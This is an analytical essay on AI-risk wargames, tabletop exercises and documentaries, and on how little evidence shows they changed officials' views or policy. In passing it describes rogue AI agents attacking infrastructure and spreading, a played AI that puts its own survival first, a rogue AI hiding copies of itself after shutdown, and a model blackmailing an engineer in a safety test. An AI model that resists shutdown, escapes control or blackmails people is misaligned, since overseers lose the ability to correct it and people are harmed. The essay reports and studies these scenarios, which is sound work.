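RAND has used the same method for a longer series in the United States, called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario about rogue AI agents. The players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a security crisis, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. A run lasts two hours and needs no preparation. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future,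 in a world that otherwise resembles the present.

The exercise begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players said that if China had done it, this would be an act of war, and America should prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, America would want China in a broad coalition against them. If an AI agent was acting on its own, America would need China's help at once to lock down networks. Because a president could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, the players looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

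A week later in the story, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they do not communicate. All four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how, and their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Players in one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications any response would rely on. In every run, participants said they would want a back channel to Beijing set up before the crisis began.

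In 2025, several members of the House committee heard about loss of control and concluded that America had to beat China. The players in this exercise could not stop at that conclusion, because the scenario included a rogue AI that threatened both countries. But the script also ruled out concluding that the threat was imaginary or that it was China.

Another scenario in the series deals with the misuse of AI to create biological threats. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants had to judge whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or transforms them, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the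 people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against a natural epidemic.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games about domestic unrest that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' grievances about AI safety and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence quickly enough to act on the difference. They also concluded that Chinese propaganda succeeded because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. RAND therefore recommends retraining for workers and credible safety commitments from the companies. The advice may be sensible, but games played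 by former officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers cannot establish why propaganda works on the public.

An official who played only the rogue-agent scenario would probably leave thinking about how to work with China, while one who played only the domestic-unrest scenario would probably leave thinking about Chinese aggression. A third scenario left more room for disagreement. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which players learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence within a year. Then an American company claims to have reached it and asks for government support. Players who were more worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those more worried about dangers to humanity were willing to give up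 some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing. The players seem to have applied opinions they already held, and there is little sign that two hours of discussion brought the two groups closer to agreement.

### Intelligence Rising: teams, secrets and dice

The players in RAND's exercises may disagree, but they all advise the same government. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game that shares its name with a film, players form rival teams. People usually call an exercise with competing players a wargame. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Three of the four authors helped create the game and ran these sessions.

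The tabletop exercise *Intelligence Rising* began as a free role-play. Fixed rules later made the experience more consistent and meant that facilitators needed less expertise, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The standard version has four teams, which represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent.

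Each turn represents two years. A team picks two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among possible advances in AI. It can keep its choices secret. All the teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and the facilitator then works out the consequences. For example, a government might use one action to propose a treaty and the other to steal a company's research. The company might sign the treaty and secretly continue the research it forbids. The game has rules for tracking each team's money and its diplomatic, military and cyber power.

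Research advances through four levels towards what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a roll of the dice helps to decide whether it is safe. Often more than one team reaches this point on the last turn. Each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending. If each team had, for example, a 70% chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be 49% with two teams and 34% with three. A careful team can therefore still lose because of a careless rival.

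The facilitators identified twelve clusters of recurring behaviour. Companies usually raced each other, and told governments that safety was important while neglecting it in their own research until late in the game. American and Chinese companies sided with their own governments, but the American ones went behind their government's back much more often. Teams routinely stole research from each other. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Teams made few agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and at least one party usually defected in secret. Disruptions to the supply of computer chips slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

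In almost every game, when a team was about to deploy the most advanced AI, the facilitator explicitly offered it the option to wait. No team delayed over safety concerns, even though many players had a background in AI safety or were familiar with the field's concerns. Some teams agreed to pause at an earlier stage, which often prevented a catastrophe, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that such caution is less realistic.

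Some of the patterns come from the rules. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and the facilitators then observed that governments usually fall behind. When an American government team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may make it pass extra checks that represent opposition in Congress or the courts, so nationalisation was predictably easier in China. The refusal to delay deployment is better evidence, because no rule required it. Still, players have victory conditions to meet and face no real consequences if they deploy a dangerous system in the last half-hour, whereas a real chief executive would have to consider their family, their reputation and possibly a prison sentence.

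The game is weaker evidence about China, because 34 of the 35 games with a physical location took place in Europe or the United States, and the other was in Singapore. Players in the role of the Chinese government usually gave safety a high priority, and the facilitators describe China as acting more responsibly and predictably than the United States. Given where the games were held, this is better evidence of how Western players imagine Beijing than of how Beijing would behave. The facilitators also noticed that many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

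### Playing the AI

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, runs a game in which someone plays the AI system itself. More than 200 people have taken part, including policymakers, according to a listing of the project's work from SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an invitation to one session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a game that opens in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. The company's leadership and its safety team are separate roles, so they can come into conflict.

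In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI for an afternoon. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. One played the American president, another played his chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which Adler's character became more capable and better at training its successors. The speed of AI progress followed *AI 2027*, but the players' choices could lead to endings other than the two in that story.

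Before the game began, Adler rolled dice to determine what the AI valued. The other players then had to deal with an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if it could not have both. Rolling dice is a neat way to represent the claim that nobody yet knows how to give AI systems the values we want.

Adler also points out that his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's would be. If the humans win such a game, they may only have outwitted Adler, and if they lose, it may be because someone ruled that a superintelligence would find a way. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a player's account of a game with prominent AI thinkers and former officials, illustrates the second problem. In the game, governments around the world unplugged the servers of an AI that had openly gone rogue, but this took them a few months, and by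 then a copy was hiding on a few other computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, but they had not played this out.

| | RAND Europe | RAND's American series | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of players | 15–20 | 10–16 | 8–12 | about 12 |
| Who they are | senior officials | officials, analysts, academics and students | mostly people who work in AI or are studying it | people with experience in fields such as AI and national security |
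| Whom they play | one country's cabinet | the president's security advisers | rival governments and companies | governments, a company, the AI and others |
| What drives the story | a script in two turns | a script in two turns | rules, dice, players and the facilitator | a forecast, dice, players and the facilitator |

### What players may learn that readers do not

Unlike readers of a scenario, who can stop to think, players have to give the president an answer before the turn ends, and delay has consequences in the story. The European officials lost time because they had no definition of a crisis, and the governments that unplugged the rogue AI acted too late. Ministers may be more likely to remember the advice to agree on a threshold in advance if they have spent half an hour arguing about one than if they have only read the advice in a report.

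The pressure in a game is artificial, however. A real cabinet could consult staff and lawyers and meet again the next morning, so a two-hour limit may make some decisions look harder than they are. The low stakes may have the opposite effect, because players know that nobody will die and that the exercise will end that day.

Playing a role can also make another actor's motives easier to see. A player who believes in AI safety but deploys a dangerous system because a rival is one turn behind learns how competition, and not only greed, can lead even well-meaning people to neglect safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that running the game convinced them that providing information and lobbying are not enough to improve AI policy, and that someone has to change the incentives. Their conclusion agrees with the criticism of the deficit model, although people who design a game about incentives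 may be especially likely to reach it.

Officials may learn most when they look for a power or a plan and find that it does not exist. In the rogue-agent exercise, players in every run wanted to shut down infected machines such as robots and vehicles, but they soon doubted that the government could. Private companies build and operate these machines, and many robots come from abroad, so the government would need cooperation from firms it might never have dealt with. Some players suggested emergency off switches. Others asked whether a switch would work if the AI already controlled the software, which led to the idea of physical switches. That idea raised concerns about security and civil rights. Players also wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure but did not have one, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

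Discoveries like these are useful because officials can check them afterwards. An official who doubts that the government can order a shutdown can ask the lawyers. Sometimes a plan that seemed to be missing in the game does exist, but nobody in the room had heard of it. An energy regulator, for example, might already have a list of vulnerable power stations. Officials can't check in the same way whether China would keep its side of a treaty on superintelligence.

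### How good is the evidence?

Most of what outsiders know about these sessions comes from after-action reports, in which the organisers summarise what participants said and decided. These reports can record a discussion well without showing that it changed the participants. This limitation matters less for RAND's American series, because Smith and colleagues set out to learn from the players which judgements, capabilities and plans a crisis would require. But RAND Europe designed its sessions to help officials engage with AI risks, and *Intelligence Rising* is mainly educational, so it is fair to ask whether their players learned anything that lasted.

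The published accounts do not show that officials learned anything from the exercises. Smith and colleagues describe their method in detail, and it includes no survey of beliefs before and after play, no comparison group and no follow-up of players' later decisions. The closest step is at the end of the second turn, when the facilitator asks players to reconsider what they did in the first. RAND's summaries of the European exercises and of those on biology and domestic unrest mention no such measurements either, though the summaries may have left them out.

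Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that big changes in players' beliefs are possible, but they stress that this is the facilitators' impression from talking to players during and just after games. They also report that players first worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, then moved on to catastrophic risks as the game progressed. However, the AI in the game becomes more powerful every turn, so the story itself steers players toward catastrophic risks. Asking players a month later what worries them would be a better test of whether their beliefs had changed. In 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues announced a separate study that would use surveys and interviews to measure the game's influence more rigorously.

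Adler says in his title that a simulation changed how he thinks about AI risk, and there is no reason to doubt him. But he was already an AI researcher who believed nobody could reliably control how AI systems behave, so a sceptical finance minister might react quite differently.

The people who attend are rarely typical of those who will have to make decisions. RAND's team invited officials whose offices dealt with AI or national security, then added people who had shown an interest in AI or whom other invitees and RAND's experts recommended. Smith and colleagues wanted a mixture of technical and non-technical people, but people with no interest in AI were unlikely to be invited. Most players in the rogue-agent exercise were not officials either.

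| Players in the rogue-agent exercise | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior government decision-makers | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 12 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 33 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. When Smith and colleagues write that participants "in all exercises" wanted something, they include the third run, which had one official and 11 analysts. The phrase also means that the wish came up in every run, but most players may not have shared it.

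The players of *Intelligence Rising* were even further from cabinet rank. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very interested in AI risk. Another 19 were for university courses, training courses or student groups. The list of clients includes AI companies, insurers and think tanks, but has no category for governments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their players have tended to be young, educated and affluent, and mostly from Europe and North America. The study is therefore poor evidence about ministers, though we may learn a good deal from it about future AI researchers.

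The facilitator has a great deal of influence, especially where players can do anything they like, because the facilitator decides whether a blockade of Taiwan succeeds or a hastily written treaty holds. In *Intelligence Rising*, the three people who made these decisions had helped design the game and later wrote up the results. They were the same gender, had similar ages and academic affiliations, shared lessons between games, and recruited new facilitators through their professional networks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list all of this as a limitation. Their account also relies partly on memory, since the facilitators had filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games.

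A facilitator in one of RAND's exercises has fewer decisions to make, because the second turn will come regardless of what the players choose in the first. RAND instead shapes the results through its choice of script and its notes. Notetakers record the capabilities and plans that players ask for, as well as those that only seem useful from the discussion. Analysts then compare the notes and decide which issues mattered most. An item in the final report may therefore be something a former deputy secretary demanded, or something an analyst inferred from an argument between two other players. RAND also made small changes to the rogue-agent scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the four groups did not face exactly the same exercise.

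Every scenario also has assumptions that players cannot change. Smith and colleagues assume that governments will probably develop policy on advanced AI mainly through crises rather than in advance, so they ask officials how to handle a disaster. Some sessions also ask what could have prevented it, but an exercise that begins with 26 deaths will produce more ideas about emergency powers than about rules for training AI models. The designers of *Intelligence Rising* made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, to show players that it might surprise them. By 2024 they thought the game's pace had been closer to reality than their original forecasts. Even if they were right, players had been learning from an assumption that the designers did not believe at the time.

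RAND plans to run the rogue-agent scenario again and may give players a capability that earlier groups lacked, such as a way to find out quickly who launched the attack. Choosing at random which groups receive it would make the exercise a better test, because comparing the groups would then show how much the capability changed their decisions. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues for more experimental wargames of this kind because they produce evidence about how people behave. Such games would still show only how people behave in games, and they would need many more groups than the four Smith and colleagues assembled.

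Someone would have to contact officials again to find out whether they learn anything useful. The organisers could ask each official before an exercise who has the authority to order an AI system offline, and then ask again six months later. They could put the same questions to colleagues who applied for a place but did not get one. They could also check whether the governments of Germany, the Netherlands and France have agreed on a crisis threshold or hired people to evaluate models since the sessions there. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month that RAND published its report, so the officials who had played a cabinet soon had a real incident to compare with FlowGPT. An interviewer could ask them whether they did anything differently because of the exercise.

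## What have films and documentaries about AI risk tried to do?

A tabletop exercise reaches about a dozen people at a time, most of them already interested in AI. A film can reach millions, including people who would never read *AI 2027* or be invited to a RAND exercise. But its viewers make no decisions, and they can stop paying attention. A film's audience size and reviews are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to tell whether the film changed a vote or a law.

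### Slaughterbots

The short film *Slaughterbots* dramatizes attacks by autonomous drones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released it in November 2017 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In the film, a technology executive presents a palm-sized drone that can recognise a face, fly to its target by itself and set off a small explosive charge. He tells his audience that nuclear weapons are obsolete and that $25 million buys enough of these "unstoppable" drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists. After about seven minutes, Russell appears and tells viewers that the film only combines existing technologies, and that letting machines choose to kill people would be devastating.

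The film's most important audience was a small group of diplomats, who saw it later that month in Geneva at a meeting on the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments were discussing autonomous weapons. Russell wanted to replace the Terminator in people's minds with something more realistic. He also wanted to convey his view that weapons that choose their own targets are weapons of mass destruction, because a few people can launch as many as they can afford. Killing a million people with rifles takes a great many soldiers, since each rifle needs a soldier to aim it.

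A month later Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, disputed the film's realism. He wrote that the American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and hack small drones, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also doubted that the proposed treaty would work, because it would not prevent terrorists from building crude versions and might not even cover the film's drones, which select their targets fairly precisely. Russell and three co-authors replied that many experts still found it plausible that such weapons could kill on a massive scale, and that the history of arms control contradicted Scharre's pessimism about bans.

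The dispute was partly about engineering, and the evidence soon favoured Russell on that point. In April 2018 a Swiss government centre set off a three-gram charge against a model of a head and concluded that a person would have very little chance of surviving. But killing half a city also depends on how well thousands of drones coordinate and what defences they meet. The Economist thought in 2017 that such coordination did not yet exist but might before long. The film's executive dismisses defences by calling his product unstoppable, and a diplomat watching in Geneva had no way to judge whether he was right.

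*Slaughterbots* drew more than two million views online. CNN's Matt McFarland thought the debate had taken a sensationalistic turn, since campaigners who had written open letters about "armed quadcopters" in 2015 were now warning of "slaughterbots". The film's effect on policy is doubtful. There was still no UN ban in 2021, when the Future of Life Institute released a sequel that again called for one. An Ipsos poll in December 2018 found that 61% of adults in 26 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had been working on public opinion since 2013. A poll also cannot isolate the effect of fiction, unlike the survey experiment that researchers have run on science fiction and autonomous weapons.

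Still, *Slaughterbots* dealt with one danger and made one demand, so a diplomat who found it convincing knew exactly what to support. Films about AI risk in general have had more trouble telling viewers what to support.

### The AI Doc

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026, covers nearly the whole subject. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology and the main subject of the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, described its origins to Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. Around the time ChatGPT arrived, people inside AI companies called Harris and his colleagues and asked them to raise awareness and "wake up the institutions". Harris took the idea of a film to friends who had made *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, which had just won several Oscars. He wanted to reach people in Kentucky,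 Louisiana and Kansas who know AI only as a helpful blinking cursor. This is close to the deficit model, because it assumes they would worry more if someone showed them what lies behind it.

The producers of *The AI Doc* asked Daniel Roher, who had won an Oscar for *Navalny*, to direct. He refused outright at first, according to Silverstein's (2026) report from the Sundance premiere, *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*. Roher's wife was pregnant, and his co-director, Charlie Tyrell, was also expecting a child. Their team held preliminary interviews with about 140 people, and Roher then interviewed more than 40 on camera, asking many of them whether this was a bad time to have a baby.

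Fox News' *'The AI Doc' Review* describes the film as having three parts. Roher first talks to people who expect disaster. He suggests that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of superintelligence, fears the collapse of humanity, and Yudkowsky corrects this to "abrupt extermination". Harris says he knows people working on AI risk who do not expect their children to reach high school. Roher then talks to optimists, among them the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, and one interviewee calls this the best time in human history to have a child. In the last part, Roher meets the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman tells him that he isn't scared and that his baby is due in March. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta never replied to the invitation, according to Screen Anarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026).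 Elon Musk accepted but then became too busy.

Roher also tries to connect the hopes for AI with the fears about it. Reality TV World's *Sundance movie review*, by a UPI critic, gives two of his examples. The same AI that could cure cancer could help make a biological weapon, and the same AI that tutors a child could spy on that child for a company. Roher's wife, Caroline Lindy, brings him back to a more realistic view when he becomes too hopeful or too fearful. At the end of the film, experts suggest five things viewers can do.

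The question about children suits a general audience because the expert has to turn an abstract opinion into a decision anyone can understand. But it is a poor way to compare experts, because two researchers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% could give opposite answers if one is more cautious or wants children more. Denise, who also puts the chance at 10%, has never regretted having children.

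The film also includes the blackmail test that Jack Clark described to Congress in 2025. Metro Weekly's *The AI Doc Explores Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a model blackmailing "the company's lead engineer" over an affair, while in Silverstein's version the victim is a chief executive. Neither account mentions that this was a test with a fictional victim. The film may well have made this clear, but two attentive viewers writing for the public left it out, and most people who describe a film to their friends will be less careful.

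### Too alarming, or too kind to the companies?

Most critics liked *The AI Doc*. On Rotten Tomatoes, 86% of 57 reviews were positive, and Metacritic gave it a weighted average of 65 out of 100 from ten reviews. Critics disagreed about how worried the film should leave people. Metro Weekly thought the optimists sounded naive and the pessimists more realistic, because most of the disasters the pessimists describe begin with a company putting profit before safety. The UPI critic thought the film allayed the most extreme fears. Silverstein wrote that it clearly presents AI as the biggest danger of the moment. But according to LiFO's Greek article *Το The AI Doc βγαίνει στις αίθουσες*, the Associated Press described the film as an attempt to explain AI without openly taking sides, and the New York Times found it ultimately more confusing than clarifying.

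Some of this confusion is probably unavoidable. Screen Anarchy found the two-sided approach frustratingly noncommittal on the surface, but added that it reflects how uncertain everyone is. Letting the most worried and the most hopeful people speak in turn shows the range of opinion, but not where most researchers fall in it. A viewer who hears about extermination and then the end of scarcity would have trouble guessing that the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk of extinction or something similar at 5%.

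A different complaint is that frightening people helps AI companies. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) reports that a panel of professors, speaking after a screening at the college on 28 May, agreed that the film amplifies hype and anxiety that bring these companies investment, contracts and users. The panel wanted more about present harms, such as growing inequality. In *The AI Doc обещает разобрать ИИ, но путается в страхах и оптимизме*, the Russian technology site ITZine compared the part about catastrophe to an advertisement for AI companies. Gary Marcus makes much the same charge against *AI 2027*.

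The argument may hold for investors, but it is weaker for voters. The same warning can attract capital and also increase support for regulation, which most Americans already favour. The complaint about present harms is partly about proportion. The film does cover some of them, since Silverstein mentions suicides linked to ChatGPT, deepfake abuse and the environmental effects of data centres. But Metro Weekly calls the section on energy and water brief, and ITZine says the film only briefly addresses the low-paid workers behind AI.

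David Kraemer, who chairs Dartmouth's cognitive science programme, raised what I think is a stronger objection. He said people often feel that AI has fallen out of the sky and that they can do nothing about it, although humans are building it and could agree on rules for it. A film that spends its first third on extinction could easily reinforce that feeling. Roher seems to have worried about this too. He said that cynicism about AI is "very, very easy" and may be "the only wrong answer", according to The News International's *Can AI be trusted?*, and he uses "apocaloptimist" for someone who takes the danger seriously without giving up. But in October 2026, after a series of attacks and other incidents involving AI, he said "I'm really scared" and described struggling to compartmentalise what he had learned, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026).

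ITZine also thought that Roher's questions to Altman and Amodei were too simple for such a contentious subject. Roher himself called one executive "media-trained up the wazoo" and not particularly genuine. He clearly noticed the problem, but viewers would have gained more from a question the executive had not prepared for. The makers faced a trade-off, since chief executives can decline an interview, as two of the five did. The New York Times found the interviews with the other three the most interesting part of the film.

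### From the cinema to Netflix

Few people saw *The AI Doc* in a cinema. It opened in 786 cinemas and earned $646,020 in its first weekend, according to The Numbers. Takings fell by 61% the following weekend, and the two-week total was $1,271,825. At an assumed $12 a ticket, that is about 106,000 people, or roughly one American in 3,000. On 9 April the average cinema took $26, or about two tickets.

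The home audience may be far larger. Universal released the film for home viewing on 14 April, Peacock later streamed it, and it was on Netflix by mid-September. Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, wrote in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it. That is the number of people with access to the film, not the number who watched it. *The Social Dilemma* reached 100 million people, according to Shapira, so a very large audience is possible. But people find a film on Netflix one at a time over many months, whereas much of America watched *The Day After*, the 1983 television drama about nuclear war, on the same evening.

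The evidence on how ordinary viewers reacted is anecdotal. Upworthy's *'The AI Doc' documentary on Netflix is horrifying, hopeful, and beautifully human* describes the reaction of a writer who had been avoiding the subject of AI and usually skips technology documentaries in favor of Jane Austen. She clicked on this one because experts were struggling to answer the question "What is AI?", and she was riveted for two hours. She is the kind of viewer Harris hoped for. Ted Tremper, one of the producers, told Shapira that when he watched the film with his father, his father leaned forward and said "Wow". Shapira then pointed out that many people hear such discussions, agree, call them food for thought and walk away, and their concern fades.

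The makers tried to prevent this with a campaign. A website tells viewers that governments and AI companies are deciding the future without them, and asks them to demand a say. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc*, a page for people who have seen the film, offers a discussion guide and invites them to join what it calls the Human Movement. It also sets out seven principles, which a longer "AI Roadmap" turns into proposals for laws, product design and social norms.

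| Principle | Harm it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| Companies should build AI safely and openly, and test it before it reaches the public | Accidents and misuse |
| Companies owe the public a duty of care | Accidents and other harm to users |
| AI should serve human well-being and not imitate people | Manipulation of users |
| AI should not automate away meaningful work | Economic disruption |
| AI should not come at the expense of rights and freedom | Surveillance and misuse of personal data |
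| Countries should agree on limits | Misuse by governments |
| Power over AI should be shared | Concentration of power |

None of the seven principles mentions loss of control, although the film begins with people who expect AI to kill everyone. The first principle comes closest, but it asks for tests before AI products "reach billions of people". Like Representative Krishnamoorthi's rule about release, it therefore does not cover what companies do with a model internally. The roadmap may be stricter than this short version, but a viewer whom the film left terrified of Yudkowsky's prediction, and who read only the principles, could end up campaigning for better chatbot design.

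The choice makes more sense as coalition politics. The campaign's allies include the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risks; Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children; a network of engaged Buddhists; and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish security think tank. These groups can agree on a duty of care much more easily than on halting superintelligence development. The film's reception also suggests that a broad coalition is possible. Fox News praised it, while Becker (2026) called it an "AI doomer doc" in *What Are the Odds?*, an article for the conservative site RedState. If opinion on AI risk had already split along party lines, the two outlets would probably have agreed.

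The Center for Humane Technology asks viewers to share the film with five people and host a screening, but its page has no information on how many have done so, how many have joined the movement, or whether any legislator has adopted one of the principles. There were also attempts to reach politicians. The Alliance for Secure AI's *Screening of THE AI DOC* advertised a premiere-night showing at a cinema in Washington's Georgetown district, but the invitation was not specifically for legislators and is not evidence that any came. In May, Siskind and Gormely (2026) told congressional staff in *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise* that they needed to see the film. Both writers work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, so this was an ally's recommendation, and it doesn't show whether staff took the advice.

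There is no good evidence so far that *The AI Doc* has changed any policy. Becker's headline paired the film's Netflix release with a Senate bill for an AI "kill switch", and the two did come within days of each other. But the film had already been out for almost six months, and the senator who filed the bill in mid-September could have been responding to the Hugging Face break-in or to the warnings from Anthropic insiders.

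### Intelligence Rising

The documentary *Intelligence Rising* is aimed much more directly at people in power. Its director, Elena Andreicheva, filmed Marc Warner, the chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, as he brought together well-known figures for a wargame in which they represent powers including America, China and the European Union in a series of crises. SXSW London, which showed the film in June, lists a cast that includes the retired generals Stanley McChrystal and Patrick Sanders; the economist Pippa Malmgren, who advised President George W. Bush; Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. CPH:DOX, the Copenhagen documentary festival where the film premiered in March, describes Warner as a father who has spent most of his life developing AI and now spends most of his time wondering whether that was a good idea.

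The film shares its name with the academic game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, but the game in the film appears to be a separate design. SXSW London credits the film's game to Warner, who did not co-write the study, and does not mention the earlier game. Warner may have borrowed from it, since both games involve rival governments and advanced AI. Either way, the results of the 43 academic games are not evidence about the game in the film.

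Creative Visions' *We can make AI's hardest decisions feel real*, an appeal for donations, explains the film's purpose. The makers want to show the film to decision-makers and run wargames in America and elsewhere, so that leaders take the problem seriously and practise before they face it. They write that everyone would sleep better if every government had played a version of the game. For the general public, they plan to pair screenings with short "wargame tasters".

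This plan addresses a weakness of film, that the audience only watches other people decide. An official who sees McChrystal hesitate may learn something about the problem, but he will not find out that his own ministry lacks the authority to shut down a data centre. He might discover that if he had to play through the decision himself. But a taster exercise would presumably be shorter than RAND's two-hour exercises, and there is little evidence that officials learn anything lasting even from those.

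The appeal also says that this was the first time the world's most senior technologists, strategists and policymakers had wargamed an AI crisis together. Whether that is true depends on who counts as "most senior", because former senior officials had already played RAND's rogue-agent scenario in 2025. But viewers of Andreicheva's film can watch well-known people argue and can judge their reasoning directly, whereas RAND's readers get an analyst's summary of what players said.

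Elena Rubashevska, who reviewed the film for the magazine El Hype, points out that the players in the game always know they are being filmed, which inevitably shapes what they do. A general with a public reputation may be reluctant to propose a first strike or to admit that he doesn't know what to do. Rubashevska also found the game overwhelmingly Western and male, and thought the Europeans and Americans behaved predictably, with the Europeans expressing "deep concern" rather than acting.

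Her main complaint is about tone. The players sit in a futuristic room with shimmering lights and ominous music, and she thought the atmosphere left viewers little space to consider the arguments. The makers would presumably disagree, since they describe the film in their appeal as "not a warning about AI" but a rehearsal and an attempt to demystify the problem. But SXSW London, which had good reason to present the film as its makers wished, told its audience to expect "a stark warning".

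Rubashevska also thinks that AI changes too fast for documentaries, so films like this one risk being out of date when they are released, and that newsletters and podcasts often serve people better. The objection applies to *The AI Doc* as well. Both films premiered months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so neither could include the best real example of the behaviour that worries their interviewees and players. The planned wargames partly address this problem, because the organisers can rewrite a scenario between sessions much more cheaply than they can reshoot a film.

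*Intelligence Rising* has had a small audience so far. In late October, the British Council's database of British films listed only festival selections in Denmark and London. In their fundraising appeal, the makers describe what they hope to do with governments but report no games with them yet. Rubashevska reviewed the film as a critic, not as one of the ministers or generals in its intended audience, and there is no evidence yet to judge its effect on policy.

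### Online video

These stories may have reached their largest audience on YouTube. In July 2025, the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours released *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a half-hour video retelling *AI 2027*. It had several million views within months. The sequel to *Slaughterbots*, released in 2021, passed two million views within nine days. By comparison, *The AI Doc* sold perhaps 106,000 cinema tickets.

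Hours watched are a fairer comparison than views and tickets, since a cinema-goer usually stays to the end and many YouTube viewers leave within a minute or two. If 106,000 people sat through all 104 minutes of *The AI Doc*, they watched about 184,000 hours in total. If the average view of the 80,000 Hours video lasted only a quarter of its length, or seven and a half minutes, about 1.5 million views would match that. On this assumption, the video has been watched for more hours than the film was in cinemas, though perhaps not for more than the film has been on Netflix.

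These numbers measure only reach. YouTube tends to recommend videos to people who have watched similar ones, so much of the audience may already have been interested in AI, like the people who came to the Harvard book talk. View counts also don't show whether viewers came away worried or just enjoyed a thriller about China.

Online videos are quick and cheap to make, which should help them keep up with events, but old ones keep circulating unchanged. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts, yet anyone who watches the 80,000 Hours video today will still hear the original story and dates.

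## Did earlier dramas and exercises change policy?

Campaigners who hope that films about AI will change policy can point to older films about other dangers. Their favourite examples are two American films from 1983. *The Day After* shows a nuclear war through the lives of ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri, and in *WarGames* a teenager nearly starts a nuclear war by breaking into a military computer. StarTalk's *How Storytelling Prevented Nuclear War* discusses both alongside the Future of Life Award, a prize from the institute that released *Slaughterbots*. The case that *WarGames* changed policy is much stronger than the case for *The Day After*, which Lawfare's *The Chatter Podcast* credits with changing President Reagan's thinking about nuclear war and so helping to "alter the course of history".

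### The Day After and its viewers

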